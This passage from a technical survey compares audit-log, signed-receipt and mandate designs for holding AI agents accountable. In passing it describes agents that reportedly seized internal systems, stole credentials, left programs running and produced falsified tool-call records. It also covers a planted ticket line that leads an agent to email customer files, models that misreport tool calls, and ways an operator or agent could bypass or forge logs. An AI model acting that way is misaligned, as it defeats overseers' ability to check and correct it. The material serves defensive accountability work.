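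#### Injected tampering

The full system scored perfectly, catching all ten attempts at each of the four kinds of tampering with no false alarms. With the hash chain alone, the recorder missed cases where the final entry was edited or deleted, because there was no later entry to check it against.

The score depends on how skilled the simulated tamperer was. In the editing test, the program changed an entry without updating the later hashes. If it had recomputed them, the chain could not have caught the change. The tree caught edits to the final entry, which the chain missed, only because the program also left the batch's stored hashes unchanged. Only the last column covers an owner who recomputes everything. For that test, the researchers recorded a second, internally consistent history. The most important result in the table for a dispute with an operator is that anchoring caught all of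 these substitutions, while the chain and the tree caught none.

Tests of this kind can find mistakes in software, such as a field that the programmers forgot to include in the hash. They cannot show that a system resists attacks that nobody injected, such as stealing the depositor's key or switching off the recorder. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) ran 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack on their own system and caught every one, but they write that the numbers "confirm the mechanism, not a security property".

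#### Searching the log

The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the entries that explained them. In the plain log, a keyword search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, of which one was right. A keyword search for whether another agent had delegated the command returned 13 entries, again with one right. When they searched the named fields instead, they got only the right entry each time.

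This improvement comes from the fields rather than the cryptography, since the version with fields but no hash chain did just as well. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries themselves. They compared their recorder with a keyword search, and an ordinary debugging tool with named fields might have done as well as the recorder.

### Right to History and Proof of Execution

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, and built a program called PunkGo to provide one. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks their permissions and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. A typical action takes about 1.3 milliseconds or less.

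PunkGo only partly protects an owner from a dishonest agent. The agent runs commands itself and then reports the commands and their results. PunkGo checks only the form of the report, so an agent could run one command and report another. PunkGo also doesn't log the actions it refuses, so an agent could try ten forbidden commands before finding a permitted one, and the log would show only the permitted one.

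The design offers much less to a third party in dispute with the owner, because an owner with administrator rights can stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves this case out of the threat model and notes that outsiders would have to compare roots to detect two versions of the log. PunkGo can export signed roots for that purpose, but it does not yet anchor them anywhere.

Rhodes and Kang focus on whether the agent had permission and whether the log is complete. In their design, a contract lists what the agent may do and for how long, and a gateway allows or refuses each action. Only one component, the effector, holds the passwords needed to change anything, and it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the log before making a change. If no other component can obtain those passwords, every change has a log entry. The system issues a certificate for a run only if the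 permissions, the log and the inputs needed to replay the run all pass its checks. In a prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds per run.

The paper also puts a limit on the chance that a run passes these checks even though it broke the rules:

chance ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term covers forged signatures and two different inputs with the same hash. The other three terms are the chances that the log missed a change, that a step relied on an undeclared input, and that the log's clock ran backwards. Rhodes and Kang give no values for these three because they depend on how well a company manages its passwords, software and clocks. The formula is useful mainly as a list of what an auditor should inspect. It also assumes that the keys of the gateway and the log are safe, so it does not hold if the operator controls both.

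A certificate does not show that the contract was sensible. If the support company's contract let the agent email customer files to anyone, the harmful email would get a valid certificate, and that certificate would be evidence against whoever wrote the contract.

### Draft formats at the IETF

If every company used the same log format, an investigator could check any agent's log with the same tools. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has not adopted such a format for agents. Three current drafts address the problem, but all are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed. Anyone may submit a draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it.

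The weakest is version 01 of *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft that expires on 8 March 2027. It packs a session's log, a signature and a small checking program into one file that a recipient can verify offline. But each entry's hash covers only the entry's number, session, action type, tool, cost and time, plus the previous hash. It leaves out the inputs and outputs so that a company can shorten or redact them. In the support ticket case, someone could replace the stranger's address with the employee's and the file would still pass verification. A test that edited the inputs would reveal this. Stone concedes that an agent in charge of its own logging could invent a consistent history from the start.

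*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers more of each entry. Version 01 is dated 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027. The draft requires software to record a refusal before the refused action would have run, because a refusal logged afterwards does not prove that anything stopped the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. It recommends that a separate component write the log in deployments with stronger identity checks.

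Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores their hashes instead. This protects privacy, but an investigator learns nothing from a hash unless somebody has kept the original text. The draft also lets a company replace an entry with a deletion marker when someone exercises a right to erasure, and a checker then accepts the break in the chain. Unless somebody reviews each deletion, a company could use the marker to remove evidence.

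In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by shared identifiers. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-refundable business-class ticket after three companies' agents pass the request along. With linked records, the traveller could find out which agent changed the request. The draft, also at version 01, is an outline without a finished format and expires on 11 March 2027.

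In May 2026, Henk Birkholz, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), on 6 July, and its history page gives no reason. A company that advertises an "IETF format" for agent logs is therefore relying on a draft that has not been through the IETF's consensus process.

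### Would it have protected the Hugging Face evidence?

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites the July attack as the reason for a similar design. Brömme claims only that anchoring would have made it harder to rewrite records that software had captured before the tampering. The claim holds up for some of the weaknesses in the Hugging Face evidence.

A flight recorder would have been most useful for the message board, because agents had administrator access to its host system before OpenAI copied the board. Agents posted by making tool calls, so a recorder between the agents and their tools could have hashed each message as an agent sent it. The outside researchers could then have compared OpenAI's copy with the anchored values. At the layer-2 prices above, anchoring 70,000 messages in a single log would have cost less than two dollars.

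With an anchored log, the researchers might also have found, without sampling, the gaps in OpenAI's early selection of transcripts. If one log had numbered every agent's tool calls, they could have seen the missing numbers immediately. This would have required OpenAI to include all the agents from the beginning, because an anchor cannot reveal that an undisclosed log exists.

The recorder would help less with timing. It would have supplied the times that the transcripts lacked, but those times come from its own clock, and an anchor proves only that an entry existed by the time of the deposit. If each agent had a separate recorder, the anchors could not show which of two actions a few seconds apart came first. Brömme also warns that the order of deposits on a blockchain can reflect fees and network delays. A single recorder that numbered all the calls would at least show the order in which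 they reached it.

Anchoring doesn't protect against an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. If a recorder had taken its entries from the July transcripts, it would have hashed and anchored the agents' falsified tool calls along with the real ones. Every later check would have passed, and a careless reader might have taken that as proof that the calls happened. Brömme describes a worse case where a compromised logging component suppresses the real message and anchors a harmless substitute. Certificate Transparency has the same limit, since its logs can prove that an authority issued a certificate, but not that the authority was right to issue it.

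The recorder's position therefore matters more than the strength of its hash. If the recorder itself passes each call to the tool, it will log the call that ran, provided the agent cannot reach the recorder. The July agents took control of shared internal systems, so they might have controlled a recorder there too. Schneier and Kelsey's limit would then have applied, and the entries already anchored would have been safe, but the agents could have falsified any later ones.

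Missing entries are just as hard to handle. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete record. If an action bypasses the recorder, it leaves no entry and therefore no broken link. In July, a recorder at OpenAI could have logged the commands that agents sent to the rented sandbox, but not the later actions of a program they had left running there. It would also have omitted the reasoning text, which supplied most of the evidence about the agents' motives.

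Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to the tools inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Outsiders could then confirm that the gateway was the published version and that nobody had disabled its logging. They have not built this, and it would not record an action that reached the outside world by another route. Passwords that only the gateway holds, as in Rhodes and Kang's design, would close some of those routes, though the July agents had stolen working credentials for Hugging Face's systems.

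## Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

In July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving a proper entry in the customer's audit log. Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing a product that depended on those entries. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, the gap could arise by chance, or a user could cause it by wording a request in a certain way. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files unnoticed.

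When Copilot accesses a file, the log normally records a Copilot interaction instead of the file-access event that a person opening the file would create. So when the Copilot entry failed, the log had no file-access event to show that the file had been accessed.

Korman reported the defect to Microsoft on 4 July. Microsoft said it would complete the fix on 17 August and he could publish the next day. It rated the defect "important" but did not assign it a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw. On 14 August it told him that it did not plan to notify customers. Microsoft first argued that a CVE was unnecessary because customers did not have to do anything, and later that the defect was not "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. He mainly objects that the fix did not fill the gaps in older logs, and that customers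 who keep those logs to meet legal duties would not know the gaps were there.

heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so the logs may have been unreliable for a year. Most of the public evidence comes from Korman, who quotes Microsoft's messages about the fix. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists only his report and describes the defect as alleged. Nobody has published how many customers or files it affected.

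### Documented events that never reached the log

Other researchers soon found gaps in the logs of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the tool logged administrative activities by default. In August 2025, Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, created a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for log entries to appear. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of documented event were missing: changing how users log in to the agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it, and publishing a new version.

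Together, these gaps could have hidden an entire data theft. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the agent, and questioned it anonymously from outside. The log would have contained neither the changes nor the conversations.

By October, Microsoft had fixed all four. In November, Datadog found that two were again missing from the log, at least sometimes. Microsoft said in December that it was preparing another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers reported that they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, which Microsoft said was working as intended, and Microsoft changed the documentation to match.

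A missing entry is good evidence that nothing happened only if the log reliably records that kind of event. An investigator can check this the way Datadog did, by performing the action and looking for the entry. But this only shows how the software behaves on the day of the test. An outsider cannot install last year's version of Copilot and test it, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers.

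### Why a second writer helps

In both cases, the only record of what Microsoft's software had done came from the software itself. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, none of which keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

They also ran agents in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the record saved by SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had refused these calls, often because the model had requested several at once, and had recorded neither the requests nor the refusals.

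The researchers then removed, changed or added one item in each of 66 records. By comparing the records with the ledger, they caught 64 of the 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test, they made an agent's software write false records from the start and protect them with its own hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example similar to the support ticket case. A company's signed agent log passes every check and shows three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the same account. The comparison proves that the fourth email exists, but not who sent it. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which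 program sent each message.

Zhao also proves that no reliable test can confirm a claim such as "every email was approved" from the operator's own records alone, even if they are signed and hash-chained. If the operator could have left out an unapproved email, the records would look the same whether or not one was sent.

The researchers owned the sandbox in the *Hearsay* experiments. In a real dispute, the operator would probably own it, but somebody else often owns the services an agent calls.

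### How the Sello protocol works

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service an agent calls signs a receipt for every call it receives. The receipts go to the agent's owner, the person or company the agent works for. The owner may run the agent or pay a hosting company to run it.

The owner has a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A call to a mail service would work like this:

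1. The owner obtains an authorisation token for the agent, a digital pass that services accept. The token contains the owner's public key and the addresses of one or more public logs. Its issuer signs all of this, so the agent cannot swap in a different key without making the token invalid.
2. The agent presents the token and asks the mail service to send a message.
3. The mail service checks the issuer's signature, then sends the message or refuses.
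4. The service writes a receipt, encrypts it with the owner's public key, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own secret key.
5. The service submits the result to a public log, which is a Merkle log whose roots independent witnesses also sign. The log returns a proof that it has included the entry.
6. Later, the owner computes the token's hash and asks the logs for every entry filed under it.
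7. For each entry, the owner checks the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

In short:

receipt = Sign(service's secret key, Encrypt(owner's public key, body))

The receipt's body contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result (success, error or denied), and the time by the service's clock. Services can add their own fields. The agent and its host don't have the services' signing keys, so they can't forge a receipt. They also can't remove one from the log unnoticed.

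The receipt holds only hashes of the input and output, so unless somebody kept the email itself, the receipt proves only that the agent made some request of that type at about that time.

The encryption makes it safe to store receipts in public, but anyone reading the log can still see the hash of the token and which service signed an entry. They could count how often one agent used a particular service, even without knowing whose agent it was.

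Figuera measured the size and speed of the receipts on a laptop with an Apple M2 processor. A complete signed envelope takes 467 bytes, however large the email or file. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These times don't include reaching a public log, because the test used a simulated log on the same machine. The service could submit receipts to the log in the background, so the agent would not have to wait. A service handling 1,000 calls per second would still use about 0.45 seconds of processor time every second on receipts.

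### Missing and misleading receipts

An action that involves no participating service produces no receipt. If an agent deletes files on its own machine or smuggles data out through domain name lookups, the owner sees nothing in the log. An empty log might mean that the agent was idle, worked locally, or called services that do not use Sello. Figuera suggests that some services could send regular signals while an agent is running, so that an interruption would be noticeable. However, the agent's host could block those signals, and the current version does not include them.

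An agent's owner also gets no receipt when the agent uses a stolen token. The service encrypts the receipt to the key in the token, so it goes to the victim of the theft instead. If the credentials that OpenAI's agents stole in July 2026 had been Sello tokens, their rightful holders might have noticed strange receipts early, but the receipts would not have identified OpenAI.

The log may also withhold receipts. If twenty entries match a token and the log returns only ten, all ten will pass every check, and the owner cannot tell that the others exist. Figuera describes three remedies, none of which the first version of Sello requires: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs.

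A service might also lie by working with the agent's host to sign receipts for calls that never happened, or by sending a genuine receipt again with a new time. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, and suggests comparing receipts from different services that took part in the same task. To deal with repeats, the owner treats receipts as one event if they match in every field and fall within the same second. This rule could also merge two real events, such as when a faulty agent sends the same email twice within a second and gets the same response.

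A service's receipt may not be independent evidence whenever the same company runs the agent. Microsoft makes Copilot and runs the service that stores many of the files Copilot reads. Different software would have written a receipt from that service, so the receipt might have exposed the gap in the Copilot log. But in a customer's dispute with Microsoft, both records would come from Microsoft.

If the owner loses the private key, nobody can read past receipts. A thief who steals a service's signing key can forge receipts until the registry revokes the key. Sello then rejects receipts that reached the log after the revocation date. It uses the log's time because a thief could write any date into the receipt.

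The most serious problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts. They would bear the cost, the agent's owner would get the benefit, and a signed receipt could become evidence against the service. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. Software is not the main obstacle, since the Sello project released a Python package in June 2026 that lets a developer add receipts by marking the functions an agent can call. Figuera hopes that a law will require receipts, that payment systems will refuse to pay services that do not issue them, or that customers will pay more for services that do. Refusing payment might work soonest for purchases, where a payment company can set the terms, but it would not help with a free ticket system or an internal database.

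### Receipts signed by the agent's own software

An operator can avoid the adoption problem by having the agent's software sign the receipts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such system, called NabaOS. When the model requests a tool call, the software around it runs the tool and creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts and the time. The software then compares the model's answer with the receipts.

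Signed receipts are meant to catch a model that misreports its own work, for example by claiming to have searched an inbox when it did not. Basu inserted false statements into 1,200 artificial responses and left 600 correct. The system caught 91% of the false statements overall, including 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. Models in normal use may make subtler errors than the ones Basu inserted.

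These receipts would help in the support ticket case, because the model's summary to the employee may leave out the email. The software would have a receipt for a call missing from the summary, and could warn the employee.

These receipts offer much less to an outsider. NabaOS signs with an HMAC, a code that can be verified only with the secret key that created it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. To hide the email, an operator could delete its receipt or never create it. Basu states that the signature protects the number of results, but the formula in the paper leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. Someone could change either without invalidating the signature, although a reader with the original output could spot the change.

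Similar designs differ mainly in where they put the signer. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) puts it in a wrapper around the agent, which signs a receipt for each outside call and rejects attempts to bypass it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a format for signed records of whether an agent was allowed to use a tool. In Farley's own software, as Figuera points out, a proxy between the agent and the tool signs on behalf of whoever runs the proxy, often the operator.

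*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines a signer on the operator's side with outside witnesses. A separate program holds the agent's credentials, so every call that needs a credential has to pass through it. The program keeps a hash chain of the calls it signs or refuses, and sends the latest hash to the service with each call. If the operator deletes an entry, the log no longer matches the hashes the services received. The program also emits a signed signal at regular intervals, so an administrator who stops it leaves a visible gap. It cannot observe actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file. The agent's software may report such actions, and the log labels them as reported by that software.

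### Signing the call before it runs

Most receipts are issued after the action, so a dishonest operator can carry out a call and then decide not to record it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by sending the user a signed commitment to the call before the agent's software runs it.

In this design, the provider is a company that both develops and operates an agent. The provider makes a specific promise, such as "this agent will email only the addresses on this list", and deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise can file a claim. The provider must then send its log to an independent verifier, and the user receives a fixed payment if the claim succeeds.

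The provider keeps the full log and could delete the incriminating entry before the verifier sees it. To prevent this, recording software inside the agent extends a hash chain after each entry:

h_n = H(h_{n-1} || H(T_n))

Here T_n is the nth entry, and H and || again mean hashing and joining. The recording software signs h_n together with the entry number and sends both to the user's client program.

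This protects entries that exist, but not a call that the provider runs and never records. Before each call, the software therefore computes another value:

p_{n+1} = H(h_n || H(intent))

The intent consists of the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identifier for the call. The software signs p_{n+1} and sends it to the client. The client checks the signature and that the value continues the chain it already holds, then stores the value. The call runs only after these steps. If the client does not confirm, the software cancels the call and records that it did not run.

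When the user files a claim, the provider's log must contain that exact call in position n+1. If the call is missing or different, or if the provider sends no log within three days, the verifier decides for the user. The provider then pays because evidence it was supposed to keep is missing, but the payment does not prove that the agent broke the promise.

The researchers tested this on a live blockchain. They had an agent write a file outside its permitted folder, then deleted the log entry before the provider committed the log. The verifier found no violation when the first claim left out the user's signed value, but a claim that included it succeeded. This shows that the mechanism works, but one pair of claims cannot show how often it would fail. In OpenClaw, the signed values added about 49 milliseconds per tool call, compared with the agent's typical 3.8 seconds per call.

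The scheme can punish only violations that a program can recognise in the log. Across three benchmarks, the checks found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs that contained none. In simulated customer service, the detection rate was only 16% to 19%, largely because customers had given approval in conversation, where the program could not reliably read it. When the researchers changed the agent's software to record approvals as separate data, the rate rose to between 58% and 63%.

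Hua and colleagues assume the provider has correctly installed the recording software on every path a tool call can take. A provider that leaves one path uncovered can send tool calls through it without creating an entry. The software also records only the text of a shell command, so the record might not show that an approved command deleted far more than the user expected.

### What each design would add to the support ticket

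| Design | Who signs | Who else holds evidence | Omission it exposes | Omission it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's tool receipts | The agent's software | Nobody | The model fails to mention a call | The software fails to record a call |
| *Agent Authenticator* | A separate program that holds the credentials | Each service the agent called | Someone deletes entries or stops the signer | Local actions that need no credential |
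| Verifiable Agent Insurance | Recording software inside the agent | The user's client | The provider deletes a call or never records its result | Calls on a path without the recording software |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | A public log | The agent's log lacks a call that the service received | Actions that touch no participating service |

In the support ticket case, the employee is the user, and a customer suffers the loss. Under Verifiable Agent Insurance, the evidence would be on the employee's computer, which belongs to the support company. It would protect the support company against an outside firm that supplied the agent. The customer could file a claim only if the provider had registered them beforehand.

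With Sello, the mail service's receipt would be in a public log that the support company could not alter. But the company would hold the private key, so the customer would need the company's cooperation or a court order to read the receipt. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, but nobody has built this. For now, the customer might do better to ask the mail service for its ordinary delivery records.

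If every service issued receipts and someone kept the originals, an investigator could use them to prove that the ticket system returned the ticket with the planted line to the agent, that the agent then fetched the customer file from the database, and that the mail service sent that file to the stranger's address. The times on the receipts would come from three different clocks, but they would probably be accurate enough to establish the order of events.

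None of these services receives the employee's request or the operator's standing instructions, so their receipts would not cover either. The model developer's server receives both whenever it runs the model for the operator, and it could sign a receipt for each call in the same way. Together with a saved copy of the context, that receipt would prove that the context contained the request, the standing instructions and the planted line when the model generated the call to send the file. It would not show which of those sentences prompted the model to send it.

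## Signed mandates that state what the user authorised

A mail service's receipt can prove that an agent sent an email, but not that anyone had allowed it to. Several designs therefore have the user sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, before the agent acts. The most detailed of these, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is for shopping. Google announced it in September 2025, and PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passwordless sign-in standards, has since taken over work on the specification.

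Card payments do not yet normally include a statement of what the user authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has published a draft framework for payments made by agents and asked for comments.

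### The mandates in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate in the current version, 0.2. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies, including the credential provider (such as a digital wallet) that holds the user's card details.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate approves one exact order. A user who is present at checkout approves the closed mandates directly. If the agent will buy alone, the user approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

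| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants; the agent's public key | User or agent provider | Merchant |
| Open payment | Spending limit, permitted payees and cards; the agent's public key | User or agent provider | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed list of items and prices, with its hash | Agent, or the user or agent provider if the user is present | Merchant |
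| Closed payment | Exact amount, payee and card; the same hash | Agent, or the user or agent provider if the user is present | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

The merchant signs the list of items and prices, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed list, so nobody can reuse the payment approval for a different basket without being detected. When the agent buys alone, each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on. A thief who copies an open mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key.

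The merchant verifies the signatures, compares the hash with its own latest list, and checks the order against the limits in the open checkout mandate. The credential provider does the same with the payment mandates before it releases a payment token. Each then accepts or refuses the mandate in a signed receipt. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks because it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The code must refuse any mandate with a type of limit it does not recognise.

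AP2 lets the company that supplies the agent show the approval screen and sign on the user's behalf, so the "user" signature may not be the user's own. The documentation's main example has a key labelled as the agent provider's. A mandate signed by the provider is useful to a merchant that trusts the provider, but it is much weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider over whether the user approved anything, because the provider made it. In the other arrangement, a bank or another issuer gives the user a credential and the user's own device or wallet signs, which avoids this problem.

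### Three orders with a $200 limit

In the documentation's example, the agent may buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9 from a named shop, for at most $200. The open mandates expire after an hour.

Suppose the agent finds the trainers for $199 and orders them, and every check passes. If the user later denies having authorised the purchase, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and verify the signatures. This would show that the user's key (or the provider's) was used to approve this item, shop and limit, that the shop offered the trainers at $199, and that the agent's key was used to accept the offer. The shop would then have strong evidence against a claim that the agent had no authority.

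Now suppose the price is $219 and the agent signs anyway. The shop's check passes, because the spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The credential provider compares the price of 21,900 cents with the limit of 20,000, refuses, and returns a signed error. If the payment still goes through, the documents show that it should have failed, and the investigator can ask the credential provider why it released the token.

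That assumes everyone reads the limit the same way. AP2 defines it as a whole number of cents, and the main example uses 20000, which is $200. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would approve the $219 order.

If the user approved a more expensive order by typing "fine, pay the extra" into the chat but signed no new mandate, the agent exceeded the mandate's spending limit while doing what the user asked. The signed documents prove that it exceeded the limit, but the user's approval is recorded only in the conversation.

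The limit applies to each payment, so an agent could also try to place two $199 orders within the hour. The specification forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. However, it only allows credential providers and networks to refuse overlapping orders and does not require them to. A separate budget limit covers repeated purchases, and someone has to keep a running total to enforce it.

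An agent can stay within the mandate's limits and still place an order the user did not want. In another of the documentation's examples, the mandate lists red and blue shoes as equally acceptable. Suppose the user had told the agent to buy the red pair only if the blue had sold out, and the agent buys red while blue is in stock. Every check passes, because the standard limits cannot express an order of preference. The record proves that the agent was authorised to buy red, which probably protects the shop. Nobody can tell from it whether the agent ignored an instruction, because the mandates do not contain the conversation. Keeping users' prompts private is one of AP2's stated aims.

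AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover dispute procedures, how long mandates must be kept, or how to retrieve them. The merchant and the payment companies hold different halves of the record, so the user depends on them or on the shopping agent's copies. Card networks still have to decide who bears the loss in a dispute.

### From the user to an agent, and to a second agent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google and designed to work with AP2, uses three signed layers when an agent buys alone:

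1. The credential provider signs a statement that links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts from 24 hours to 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final order, with one part for the card network and another for the merchant. This layer lasts about five minutes.

Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so anyone who receives the final order can trace it back to the user. If the user is present, the device signs the final order and the agent only forwards it.

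Software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but the specification treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), which announced the system, gives buying an item "in the right size" as an example of what people might delegate. If the size appears only as a description, an order for the wrong one could pass the checks. AP2's example of buying trainers avoids this problem because the product number covers a single size. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, also wrote that the record would let all parties resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly", although the specification, like AP2's, leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

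Neither design covers a second agent. AP2 says its mandates could in principle pass from one shopping agent to another, but version 0.2 does not explain how, and Mastercard's chain ends with the first agent. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, an August paper on a system for any kind of tool call, does set rules for this. A mandate there has eight parts:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

P is the principal, the person or organisation that gives the authority, and A is the agent. Σ is the set of tool calls allowed, Γ the conditions (such as working hours), V the period of validity, and D the rules for passing authority on. σ_P is the principal's signature over everything else. If the agent issues a sub-mandate M′ to another agent, it is valid only if

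Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V

When one agent authorises another, the second may do no more than the first, must meet at least the same conditions, and may act for no longer. If the first agent needed a person's confirmation for an action, so does the second. For example, suppose the support company lets its agent read tickets and email colleagues during working hours. The agent could authorise a mailing agent to email one colleague in the next ten minutes, but not to email a customer or to work at night. The software that checks the call verifies every signature back to the company, and that each authorisation stays within the limits of the one before it.

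These rules stop the second agent from gaining authority, but it can still misunderstand its task. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF warns of "intent drift", in which constraints weaken or diverge as agents translate a request for one another. A chain of mandates for "one ticket under $3,000" could have been valid at every step even though the traveller in Kühlewind and Birkholz's example asked for a cheap flight and got business class.

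A mandate also usually does not identify the standing instructions the agent had at the time. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), another draft submitted to the IETF, would give each agent an identity computed from its system prompt, tools and configuration. If the operator rewrote the prompt, the identity would change, and an investigator would know that the permission belonged to a different version of the agent. The identity would not reflect anything the agent read later, such as a ticket.

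#### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date limits the damage if an agent goes wrong after the user has signed. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. A 30-day mandate under Mastercard's scheme leaves far more time for something to go wrong, but a user waiting for a price to drop may need that long.

A user who wants to cancel a mandate early needs a way to tell whoever checks it. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but does not specify how a merchant or bank would learn of a cancellation. Relying on the agent for this is a poor arrangement if the agent has been compromised. In Mandato, the principal signs a revocation, which is sent to every checking point and recorded in the log. A checking point refuses all calls if its list of revocations is too old. This is safer, but a fault in distributing the list could stop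 every agent that relies on it. A further IETF draft combines narrowing chains with a separate revocation status for each token.

### Checking every tool call

Mandato and aiAuthZ both apply limits to tool calls in general, including emails and file transfers. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to read or change the rules.

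| | Mandato | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | A mandate signed by the principal | A policy set by an administrator |
| What the user signs | Nothing, unless the user is the principal | Every message to the agent |
| Who can check the signature | Anyone with the public key | Only a holder of the secret key |
| Tamper evidence | Hash chain with outside timestamps | Hash chain, with outside anchoring optional |
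| Evidence that it works | A plan for tests | Tests on 15 models and a banking benchmark |

#### Mandato

Mandato is a proxy between the agent and its tools. For each call, it looks for a grant in the mandate that covers the tool and its arguments. Depending on the grant, it allows the call, holds it until a person confirms, or refuses it. It makes this decision without a language model. Each log entry identifies the exact mandates applied and the result of each test. Unlike PunkGo, Mandato also logs the calls it refuses.

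The principal can later ratify an action that the proxy refused or referred to a person. This adds a new entry and leaves the original unchanged, so an investigator can distinguish advance approval from later ratification.

Under the decision rule as Racioppi writes it, a call goes ahead if any grant allows it automatically, even if another grant in the same mandate forbids it. A manager who allowed all emails and separately forbade emails to one address would therefore not have blocked that address.

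Racioppi also writes that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. That holds only if the tools refuse every connection that bypasses the proxy, and the operator may control that setting. Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp.

There are no measurements of Mandato yet. Racioppi calls it "a system under construction" and sets targets for it. One is to log every call, even when parts of the system fail. Another is that, for calls that need no confirmation, the added delay should be at most 5% of the typical tool's running time in 95% of cases. He also plans to measure how many of the permissions that organisations want can be written in Mandato's deliberately simple language.

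#### aiAuthZ

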